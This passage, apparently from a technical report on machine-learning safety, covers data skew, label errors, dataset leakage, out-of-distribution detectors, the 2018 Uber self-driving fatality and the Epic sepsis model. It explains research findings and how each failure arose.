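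The model's error was 5–12% higher in use than in training, measured by normalized entropy, which compares a model's predictions with always guessing the average. Na and colleagues changed the training process to write the numbers into the store and read them back, as the live system does. The gap shrank from 12.1% to 1.6% for predicting which videos to select, but only from 5.2% to 3.4% for predicting whether someone would share one.

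Skew can also give training data information that the live model lacked. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) describes "future leakage", where training uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, as the most pernicious form of skew. Suppose a model makes a prediction at 10:00, and a record of something the user watched at 9:50 arrives at 10:05. A developer who later builds the training data from everything dated before 10:00 will include that record, although the model never had it. ByteDance's storage system, described in *USDB* (2026), therefore tracks which records the live model received. Without such measures, the company often saw models improve in offline tests and then do worse with real users.

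The same thing can happen in a hospital if doctors enter a diagnosis after a patient goes home but date it to the day of admission. A model trained to predict that diagnosis can then learn to copy it from the record.

Engineers have a simple test for skew that needs no labels. They run the same inputs through the training code and the live system and compare the outputs, which should be nearly identical. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that this exposed numerous bugs in the live system. An ordinary test on held-back data can miss such bugs. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for spotting unusual ship movements, reports a drill with made-up data in which the developers planted a bug in the live version's processing of inputs. The model still passed the test on held-back data, because that data did not go through the faulty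 code. The comparison revealed the bug, with an average difference of 0.61 between the two versions' scores, against a limit of 0.05. Because the data was made up, the drill shows only that the check works as designed. The comparison also cannot find a fault that both versions share.

Most of the published measurements come from recommendation systems, where a mistake loses a click. The same cause can arise just as easily in a car, for example if developers train a model on images resized by one program and the car resizes its images with another.

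### Finding wrong labels

None of these checks tests whether a label is correct. For example, a picture of a cyclist labelled "pedestrian" can pass a schema check. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in 2019, finds likely label errors by comparing the labels with a model's predictions.

1. Split the data into parts, and have a model predict each part after training only on the others. This way it can't simply repeat a label it has memorised.
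2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all the examples with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable. If it differs from the label, count the example as a likely error.
4. Use the counts to estimate how often annotators confuse each pair of classes, and send the most suspicious examples to a person or remove them.

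The thresholds account for a model that gives higher scores to some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.6 for "cyclist". If an image labelled "pedestrian" scores 0.65 for "cyclist", the label is probably wrong, because 0.65 is high for a cyclist. A score of 0.65 for "pedestrian" on an image labelled "cyclist" doesn't suggest an error, because the model usually gives pedestrians a much higher score.

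In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to the test sets of ten widely used datasets. They showed the suspicious examples to five paid workers each, along with the existing label and the model's suggestion. On average, the workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3% across the ten test sets. It was 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST, about 6% for ImageNet's validation set (commonly used for testing) and about 10% for the sketches of QuickDraw. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm had not flagged.

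Correcting the labels changed the comparison between models less than the error rates might suggest. But on the wrongly labelled images, large models often reproduced the wrong label, while smaller ones gave the right answer more often. The large models had apparently learned the annotators' habits along with the task. On ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by about 6%. A team whose data have a higher share of mislabelled images than ImageNet could therefore choose the wrong model by trusting its test labels.

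Labels for object detection can go wrong in more ways, because an annotator also has to draw a box around each object and can miss one. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues (2023) looked for errors where a detector's output disagreed strongly with the labels. Up to 71.5% of the cases they flagged in public test sets were real errors, as were 97% of those they flagged in a company's private dataset.

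This measures how many of the flagged cases were errors, but not how many errors the method missed. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) addressed that in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* by having people re-annotate the pedestrians in KITTI, a driving dataset in use since 2012. They found that at least 24% of the original pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Even the best automatic methods missed up to two thirds of the errors, so when such a tool finds no errors, that is weak evidence that the labels are right.

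### Why annotators disagree

Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, interviewed 19 people from five companies in the Swedish car industry. One interviewee worried less about boxes that were two pixels off than about objects whose class changed from one image to the next because hundreds of annotators had read the instructions differently. When people from the industry voted on annotation problems at a workshop, consistency came first with about five of the 31 votes, and pixel precision got none. With so few votes, the ranking is only suggestive.

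Unclear instructions seem to be a large part of the cause. Interviewees said that annotators often don't know whether to guess or to mark an object as unclear, and some have a fixed time for each image, such as 20 seconds. Companies that buy annotations struggle to specify what they want because there is no agreed measure of annotation quality. Carmakers give suppliers requirements such as never missing a single pedestrian, which don't specify how to label a person on an electric scooter. If half the annotators label that person a pedestrian and half a cyclist, the model will learn to give both labels about equal probability. In a test with the same kind of labels, about half its predictions for such people will be counted as wrong, whichever label it predicts.

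### Do a few wrong labels matter?

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues argue that models can learn well even when most labels are wrong. They added 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled digit in MNIST, and a model trained on the result was still over 90% accurate. This was possible because the correct label was still the most common. Of the 101 labels for each image, one is correct and the others are spread evenly over ten digits, so about 11 give the right digit and about 10 give each wrong one. With enough data, a model can learn from that difference.

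The argument depends on the errors being random. If annotators consistently skip people half hidden behind parked vans, more data from the same annotators will only reinforce the mistake. Confident learning does not help here, because the model's predictions match the labels.

It also depends on having enough examples, which is a problem for rare classes. Suppose 100 images out of 10,000 show a wheelchair user, and annotators get 1% of all images wrong at random. They will miss one wheelchair user and wrongly label 99 other images "wheelchair user", so half of the images with that label are mislabeled. With many similar images, a model could in principle still learn the right answer, but 99 correctly labeled examples may be too few.

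Wrong labels in test data do not average out. If a component is wrong 0.1% of the time and 1% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the component's mistakes, its measured error rate on a yes-or-no task is about 1.1%. A perfect component would have a measured error rate of 1%, so the two are indistinguishable on this test. Worse, if the test labels leave out the same half-hidden people as the training labels, a detector scores better by ignoring those people, because detecting them counts as a false alarm.

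Tests for language models have the same weakness. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam, contain errors. Once models score around 90%, differences between their scores can reflect errors in the answer key as much as differences in ability.

Label errors that an attacker plants on purpose are a separate problem, since the attacker can choose the ones that do most damage.

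### Leakage between training and test data

Even when the labels are correct, a test score can be misleading if the model was trained on very similar data. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that takes ten images a second moves 1.4 metres between images. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the images to training, there is a 96% chance that at least one of a test image's two neighbours is in the training data, so the test mostly measures how well the model has memorised the scene.

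The usual remedy is to put all the images from one drive on the same side of the split. In medicine, developers do the same with each patient's images. Similar images also make a test less precise than its size suggests. The formula for the margin of error assumes independent examples, but 10,000 images from 100 drives may carry little more information than 100 independent ones.

Splitting by recording isn't enough if cars return to the same streets. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined this for models that draw a map of lane lines and kerbs from a car's sensors as it drives. In the two main datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, over 80% and 40% of the validation and test samples, respectively, came from within five metres of a training sample. A model could score well by recognising the place and recalling its map. When the researchers split the data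 by location and retrained the models, all did considerably worse, and some lost more than 45 points of average precision out of 100.

Different test streets may explain a little of that drop, but hardly 45 points. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that the work also cast doubt on earlier conclusions about which designs work best, since those were based on the old splits. The right split depends on the use. A shuttle bus that always follows the same route can fairly be tested on the streets it was trained on, as long as the test images are from later days, but a car sold to the public needs a test on new streets.

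Abbaspour and colleagues also describe an automatic check for near-duplicates, which other researchers tried on two driving datasets, KITTI and Cirrus. A program reduces each image to a short fingerprint that barely changes when the image changes slightly, then looks for matches between the training and test data. This finds neighbouring frames, but probably not the same junction photographed from another lane on another day, so developers also need location records. Safety standards later required developers to demonstrate that their datasets are independent of each other.

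Preprocessing can leak information from the test set even when the data contains no duplicates. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulate 50 patients with 5,000 random measurements each and unrelated labels, so no model can have an error rate below 50% on new patients. But if an analyst picks the 100 measurements that best match the labels of all 50 patients before splitting the data, the measured error is about 3%, because the selection has already used the test labels. Analysts can avoid this by splitting the data first and fitting every later step, including scaling and filling in missing values, on the training data alone.

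Leakage is a common mistake among professionals. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields.

### Faults that preparation adds

Developers often enlarge a training set by augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing examples. They might flip, crop or darken an image and keep its label. This generally helps, but only if the label is still correct. Flipping a "turn left" sign makes it a "turn right" sign, and cropping a street scene may remove the pedestrian named in its label.

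Even a harmless-looking augmentation can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, found that random cropping lowered a model's accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%, though cropping is standard because it raises overall accuracy. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* that many such losses involve overlapping classes or images that show several objects, so a "wrong" answer may be defensible. Some losses remained after they accounted for these cases. Checking each class's accuracy before and after adding an augmentation would reveal such losses.

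Shrinking and compressing images saves storage but loses fine detail. With a typical camera, a person 50 metres away might be 34 pixels tall. Halving the resolution leaves 17 pixels, about the height of two of the blocks that the JPEG format compresses separately. A nearby car would look almost the same. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Dodge and Karam found that image classifiers stayed accurate under JPEG compression unless it was extreme, but were much less accurate with blur and noise. They tested photographs in which the object is usually large, so their result is little evidence that a model would still recognise distant pedestrians in compressed images.

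Synthetic examples can distort probabilities. When a disease is rare, developers often generate artificial patients with the disease until they make up half of the training set. If the true share is 3%, this multiplies the odds of disease by about 32. A model trained on the balanced data will estimate a 78% risk for a patient whose real risk is 10%. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) found such overestimation in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, and balancing did not make the models better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Developers can correct the odds afterwards, or leave the data alone and lower the threshold for raising an alarm.

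Simulated scenes are more useful, especially for events too rare or dangerous to stage. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) trained a model to label street scenes using images from a video game and a third of a real dataset, and it did better than one trained on the whole real dataset. Relying on simulated tests is dangerous, however, because a simulator contains only the kinds of pedestrian its designers thought of. If nobody modelled a person pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags, neither the simulated training data nor the simulated test will include one.

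## From 2017: Detectors for inputs unlike the training data

However carefully developers collect and simulate data, a deployed component will receive some inputs unlike anything in its training set. A classifier normally has no "none of these" option, so it assigns such an input to one of the classes it was trained on. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it chose.

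They also found reason for optimism, because the network usually assigned even higher probabilities to real digits. After they presented the work at a conference in 2017, many researchers looked for better ways to recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlikely to come from the distribution behind the training data. They hoped that a runtime monitor could catch these inputs in time for a car to slow down or a hospital to send the scan to a radiologist.

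### Detectors that read the network's outputs

The last layer of a classifier produces a score s_k for each class k, which can be any number. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

If the scores for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "background" are 2, 1 and 0, the probability of a pedestrian is 67%. If the pedestrian score rises to 4, the probability is 94%. Exponentials grow so fast that a modest lead in the scores produces a probability close to 100%, even when the image is noise.

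Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector takes the largest of these probabilities and rejects the input if it is below a threshold. The only data it has to store is the threshold. It can work even though the probabilities are misleading, as long as familiar inputs get higher ones than unfamiliar inputs. When a real digit was paired at random with a noise image, the digit got the higher probability in 90% of pairs.

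The softmax function depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 14, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, also takes account of how high the scores are overall:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(s_j)

The energy is −14.1 in the first case and −4.1 in the second. Networks tend to produce higher scores for inputs like those they were trained on, so the detector rejects an input if its energy is too high. Again, the detector stores only the threshold.

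### Detectors that read internal values

Other detectors use the features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final scores. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed measuring how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. Developers run the labelled training data through the network and store the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, along with one covariance matrix S, which describes how the features vary and move together within a class. For a new input with features h, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

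M(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the normal variation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 units from the mean adds (2/2)² = 1 to the squared distance on the first feature and (2/0.5)² = 16 on the second. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, developers have to store about two million numbers for the means and four million for the covariance matrix.

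Box abstraction is simpler. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, borrowed it from methods for analysing ordinary programs.

1. Run the training data through the network and record the values in one or more hidden layers, keeping only the examples that the network classifies correctly.
2. Within each class, group examples with similar values.
3. For each group, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons.
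4. In use, accept the network's answer only if the input's values all lie inside one of the boxes for the predicted class.

The grouping matters because a box bounds each neuron's value separately. If two neurons are always both near 0 or both near 1 in training, a single box also accepts an input with one at 0 and the other at 1. Two smaller boxes, one per group, reject it. The check took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop.

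A box also rejects some familiar inputs, because a new example can slightly exceed the range seen in training. With 1,000 training examples, the chance of this is about 0.2% for any one neuron. The network that Henzinger and colleagues used for traffic signs has 84 neurons in its last hidden layer. If their values were independent, about 15% of familiar inputs would fall outside the box. The traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 examples per class, and the researchers enlarged those boxes by 10%.

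| Detector | Reads | Stores | Rejects an input if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Class probabilities | Threshold | The highest probability is too low |
| Energy | Class scores | Threshold | The energy is too high |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | Class means, covariance matrix, threshold | The nearest class is too far away |
| Box abstraction | Hidden-layer values | Two numbers per neuron for each box | No box for the predicted class contains it |

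### Thresholds and scores

Developers usually set the threshold using only familiar data, choosing the value at which the detector accepts, say, 95% of held-back examples. If the detector uses boxes, they can adjust the size of the boxes instead. In a test on handwritten digits with five known and five unknown classes, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging the boxes by 9% eliminated false alarms. Tuning on familiar data controls how often the detector rejects familiar inputs, as long as runtime data resemble the held-back examples, but it does not measure how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch.

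To measure that, researchers use a second dataset as the unfamiliar inputs and usually report two numbers. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The name is confusing for safety engineers because a false positive here is a missed detection, not a false alarm.

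A detector can have a high AUROC but a poor FPR95. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 90% accepts 43% of unfamiliar inputs when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 96% for a classifier of small photographs, with pictures of scenes and random noise as the unfamiliar inputs. Their method did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs differed only subtly from the training data. The AUROC was 61% for a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text and tested on blogs.

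### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs while raising a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. In a million inputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Familiar | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. The example also assumes a strong detector, since with bell-shaped scores this performance would require an AUROC of 99%.

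A detector that checks ten camera images a second and has a 5% false-alarm rate raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. A driver would soon ignore the alarms, and a car that braked at each one would be dangerous. Waiting for several alarms in a row may not help much, because false alarms, like missed pedestrians, tend to recur from one image to the next.

AUROC and FPR95 do not reveal this problem because neither depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this and also reported a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are right. But precision depends on the mix of inputs in the test, and about three quarters of the inputs in their main test on small photographs were unfamiliar.

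### Harder tests

Early studies often used different networks and datasets, which made their detectors hard to compare. In 2022 Jingkang Yang and colleagues released OpenOOD, a library of standard tests. It separates "far" OOD inputs, such as close-ups of textures given to a classifier of objects, from "near" ones, such as a new animal that resembles those in the training data.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) ran the OpenOOD tests on models that match images to text and found that the best detector varied with the dataset and the model. Mahalanobis distance worked well when the familiar classes formed compact clusters but did worse on ImageNet's more varied images. The original softmax method remained competitive, and in 2021 *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* still described it as "nontrivial to surpass".

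*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same design but different training, and found that a network's accuracy on images like its training data did not reliably predict how well the detectors worked. A team that retrains its model to improve accuracy therefore has to test the detector again.

The standard tests may also be too easy for the specialised components common in medicine and industry. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied networks trained on a single kind of image. On images of a different kind, one such network had an average FPR95 of 26% with Mahalanobis distance and 53% with energy. New classes within the same kind of image are harder to detect. A Mahalanobis detector that used a separate "teacher" network accepted only 1% of images of a different kind, but 81% of those from new classes of the same kind. In a hospital, the equivalent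 would be a detector that rejects a holiday photograph but accepts an X-ray showing a disease missing from the training data, even though the X-ray is the more likely input and the more dangerous one to miss.

Some poor scores come from faults in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 33%, far worse than guessing, for a detector on scanned documents. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although both the network and the detector had been trained on memos. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data, the AUROC rose to 91%. A check of 24 standard pairs of datasets flagged only one as suspect, and its classes are hard to tell apart anyway. A different fault is more common in standard tests. Balachandran recounts that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that more than half the images in some widely used "unfamiliar" sets show objects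 from familiar classes.

### What familiar data cannot teach

Developers fit these detectors without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be, and better tests cannot remove this more basic difficulty. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in several settings no learning method can guarantee that more training data will bring a detector close to the best possible performance.

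When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the best detector depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie. Suppose familiar inputs follow a one-dimensional bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow the same curve centred on 2. The best detector treats larger values as more suspicious and has an AUROC of 92%. If the unfamiliar inputs are centred on −2 instead, the same detector's AUROC is 8%. A detector that measures distance from 0 in either direction scores 86% in both cases, which is safer but below the best possible score in each. Developers cannot tell which detector to use from familiar data alone, however much of it they collect.

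The impossibility results do not rule out detection in general. Fang and colleagues also derived conditions under which it can be learned, and noted that some assumptions behind the proofs may not hold in practice. In ordinary supervised learning, some guarantees hold for any distribution. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) shows that detection has no such guarantees, so developers have to justify assumptions about inputs they have not seen.

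Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think the earlier theory is too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. When they relax the requirement that one amount of data be enough for every case the theory allows, several negative results become positive. But knowing that some finite amount of data would be enough does not help a safety engineer much if that amount depends on unfamiliar inputs that nobody can specify.

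### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the approach itself is flawed. Softmax and energy detectors measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat, because it only had to learn what separates the two animals.

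They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified these with about 95% accuracy. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and when they gave it dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing.

To see whether this also happens in networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that detectors do not normally have. It still could not fully separate the harder sets. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those features, which is slightly too strong because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might do better. In a second experiment, they chose the features most useful for recognising a particular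 unfamiliar set, and Mahalanobis distance improved by over 10 percentage points on average. But the features that helped with one set made detection worse on others, so developers cannot choose them in advance.

A network's uncertainty can mislead about whether an input is familiar. The network is unsure about a familiar photograph that shows several objects, but it is as confident about some unfamiliar textures as it is about familiar images. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of softmax, energy and similar detectors was over 60%.

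Li and colleagues also tested several remedies. One was to add an "anything else" class, which they trained on cups and skyscrapers in a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines. The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to have low confidence on a collection of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most tests, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. For a car that has to recognise pedestrians in fog, the better detection isn't worth the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues think it is often better to make a model robust to such changes than to have a detector reject the altered images.

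There seems to be no direct rebuttal, but some later results support a partial reply. The argument is most convincing for networks that learn only a few classes. A network trained on a very wide range of images may have learned to tell cats from dogs before anyone adapts it to a narrower task. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested 59 combinations of large pretrained models and tasks, fitting detectors to the models' features without using class labels or retraining the models. Detection improved with better models, and the choice of detector mattered less. On a hard pair of datasets with similar classes, one detector reached an AUROC of 94% using features from DINOv3, a large image model.

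Li and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They agreed that broad training helps, but an earlier DINO model still left more than 5% of what they call irreducible error on a hard test. If scores are bell-shaped, a detector with an AUROC of 94% would also accept over a quarter of unfamiliar inputs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) provides stronger evidence against relying on size. It takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set, so they come from the same source as the familiar ones. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, every combination of detector and supervised model accepted most of the unfamiliar ones, including combinations that used a seven-billion-parameter version of DINOv3.

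### What a safety engineer can use

Safety engineers need to know what kind of problem an alarm indicates. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish three cases with the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. A third sign may be in the data, but the model failed to learn it because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

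Each case calls for a different response. The car should not be operating in China, the rare sign calls for more data, and the third sign calls for different training. None of the four detectors can tell these cases apart, and the third case may not trigger an alarm, because the sign can produce ordinary internal values. The model may also be right about an unfamiliar input, and researchers later tested the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and model errors on images of runways.

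Hodge and colleagues regard OOD detection as crucial for systems that operate with little human supervision, and want developers to decide in advance how the system will respond to each alert. Given the error rates in the harder tests, it is better to treat a detector as one safeguard among several than as proof that the car is within its domain. Engineers can check some of the domain's limits directly. For example, satellite navigation will show that a European car is in China far more reliably than analysing the traffic signs will.

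Detectors are easier to use when a false alarm does little harm. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector by trial and error. Before each movement, a second network estimates the risk of an unsafe event, such as excessive force, and how much evidence supports that estimate. This measure of uncertainty differs from the four detectors above but serves a similar purpose, since it should be high in situations the data hardly cover. If either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a recovery program moves the arm to a safer position before it tries again.

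Across two simulated tasks and the real one, the system had 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events than earlier methods that also used a recovery program. A false alarm delays the robot by a few moments, but a car on a motorway may be unable to reach a safe position.

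## From 2018: A fatal crash and medical audits expose data failures

Tests on research datasets show how a learned component can fail, but not the consequences of failure in service. From 2018 onwards, accident investigators and medical researchers supplied some evidence of those consequences. Some also examined the drivers, managers and doctors involved, so we can ask how much of each failure came from data.

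### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, over 100 metres from the nearest crossing. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recordings to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

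The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Even with the limits Uber had set on automatic braking, the car needed only about 40 metres to stop. But the system kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
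| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the class changed, the system discarded the previous positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving sideways across the road. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still have predicted from their speed that they would cross, but only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians, and it never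 classified the woman as one.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing unnecessary hard braking. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, the car would have nearly stopped before reaching her if it had braked as hard as the road surface allowed from the moment the system detected the emergency.

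The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as contributing causes. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

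Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

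Uber had not used its experience of people crossing the road away from crossings to set a requirement that the system predict their paths. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such people while the system was driving. Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times with their cameras running, so its recordings very probably contained them too. After the crash, Uber added crossing away from a crossing to the goals that the system could assign to a pedestrian, and stopped discarding previous positions. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

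### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. More than half of US hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems. In 2018, the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

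The model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, was 63%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The results below are for an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Doctors had also recognised many of the 843 cases it caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

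Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures came from the labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic took its sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such labels learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which is of little use for patients whose sepsis they overlook. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition of sepsis, but that this definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

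Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. It added that the model could have helped the 183 patients. The argument about tuning has held up better than the one about the threshold, which answers only part of the criticism. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but added to the 1,709 cases the model missed, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

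A later University of Michigan study of 77,000 adult patients examined whether the model was picking up on doctors' own suspicions. The researchers compared the model's AUROC for three sets of predictions, according to the university's summary, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
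| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

A blood culture tests for infection, so when a doctor orders one, someone already suspects a problem. The model's input records then include the tests and treatments that follow from that suspicion. As with backdated diagnoses, the inputs contained part of the answer. Some of the drop might instead be because earlier predictions are harder for any model.

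Results also depended on the hospital. External tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 47% to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

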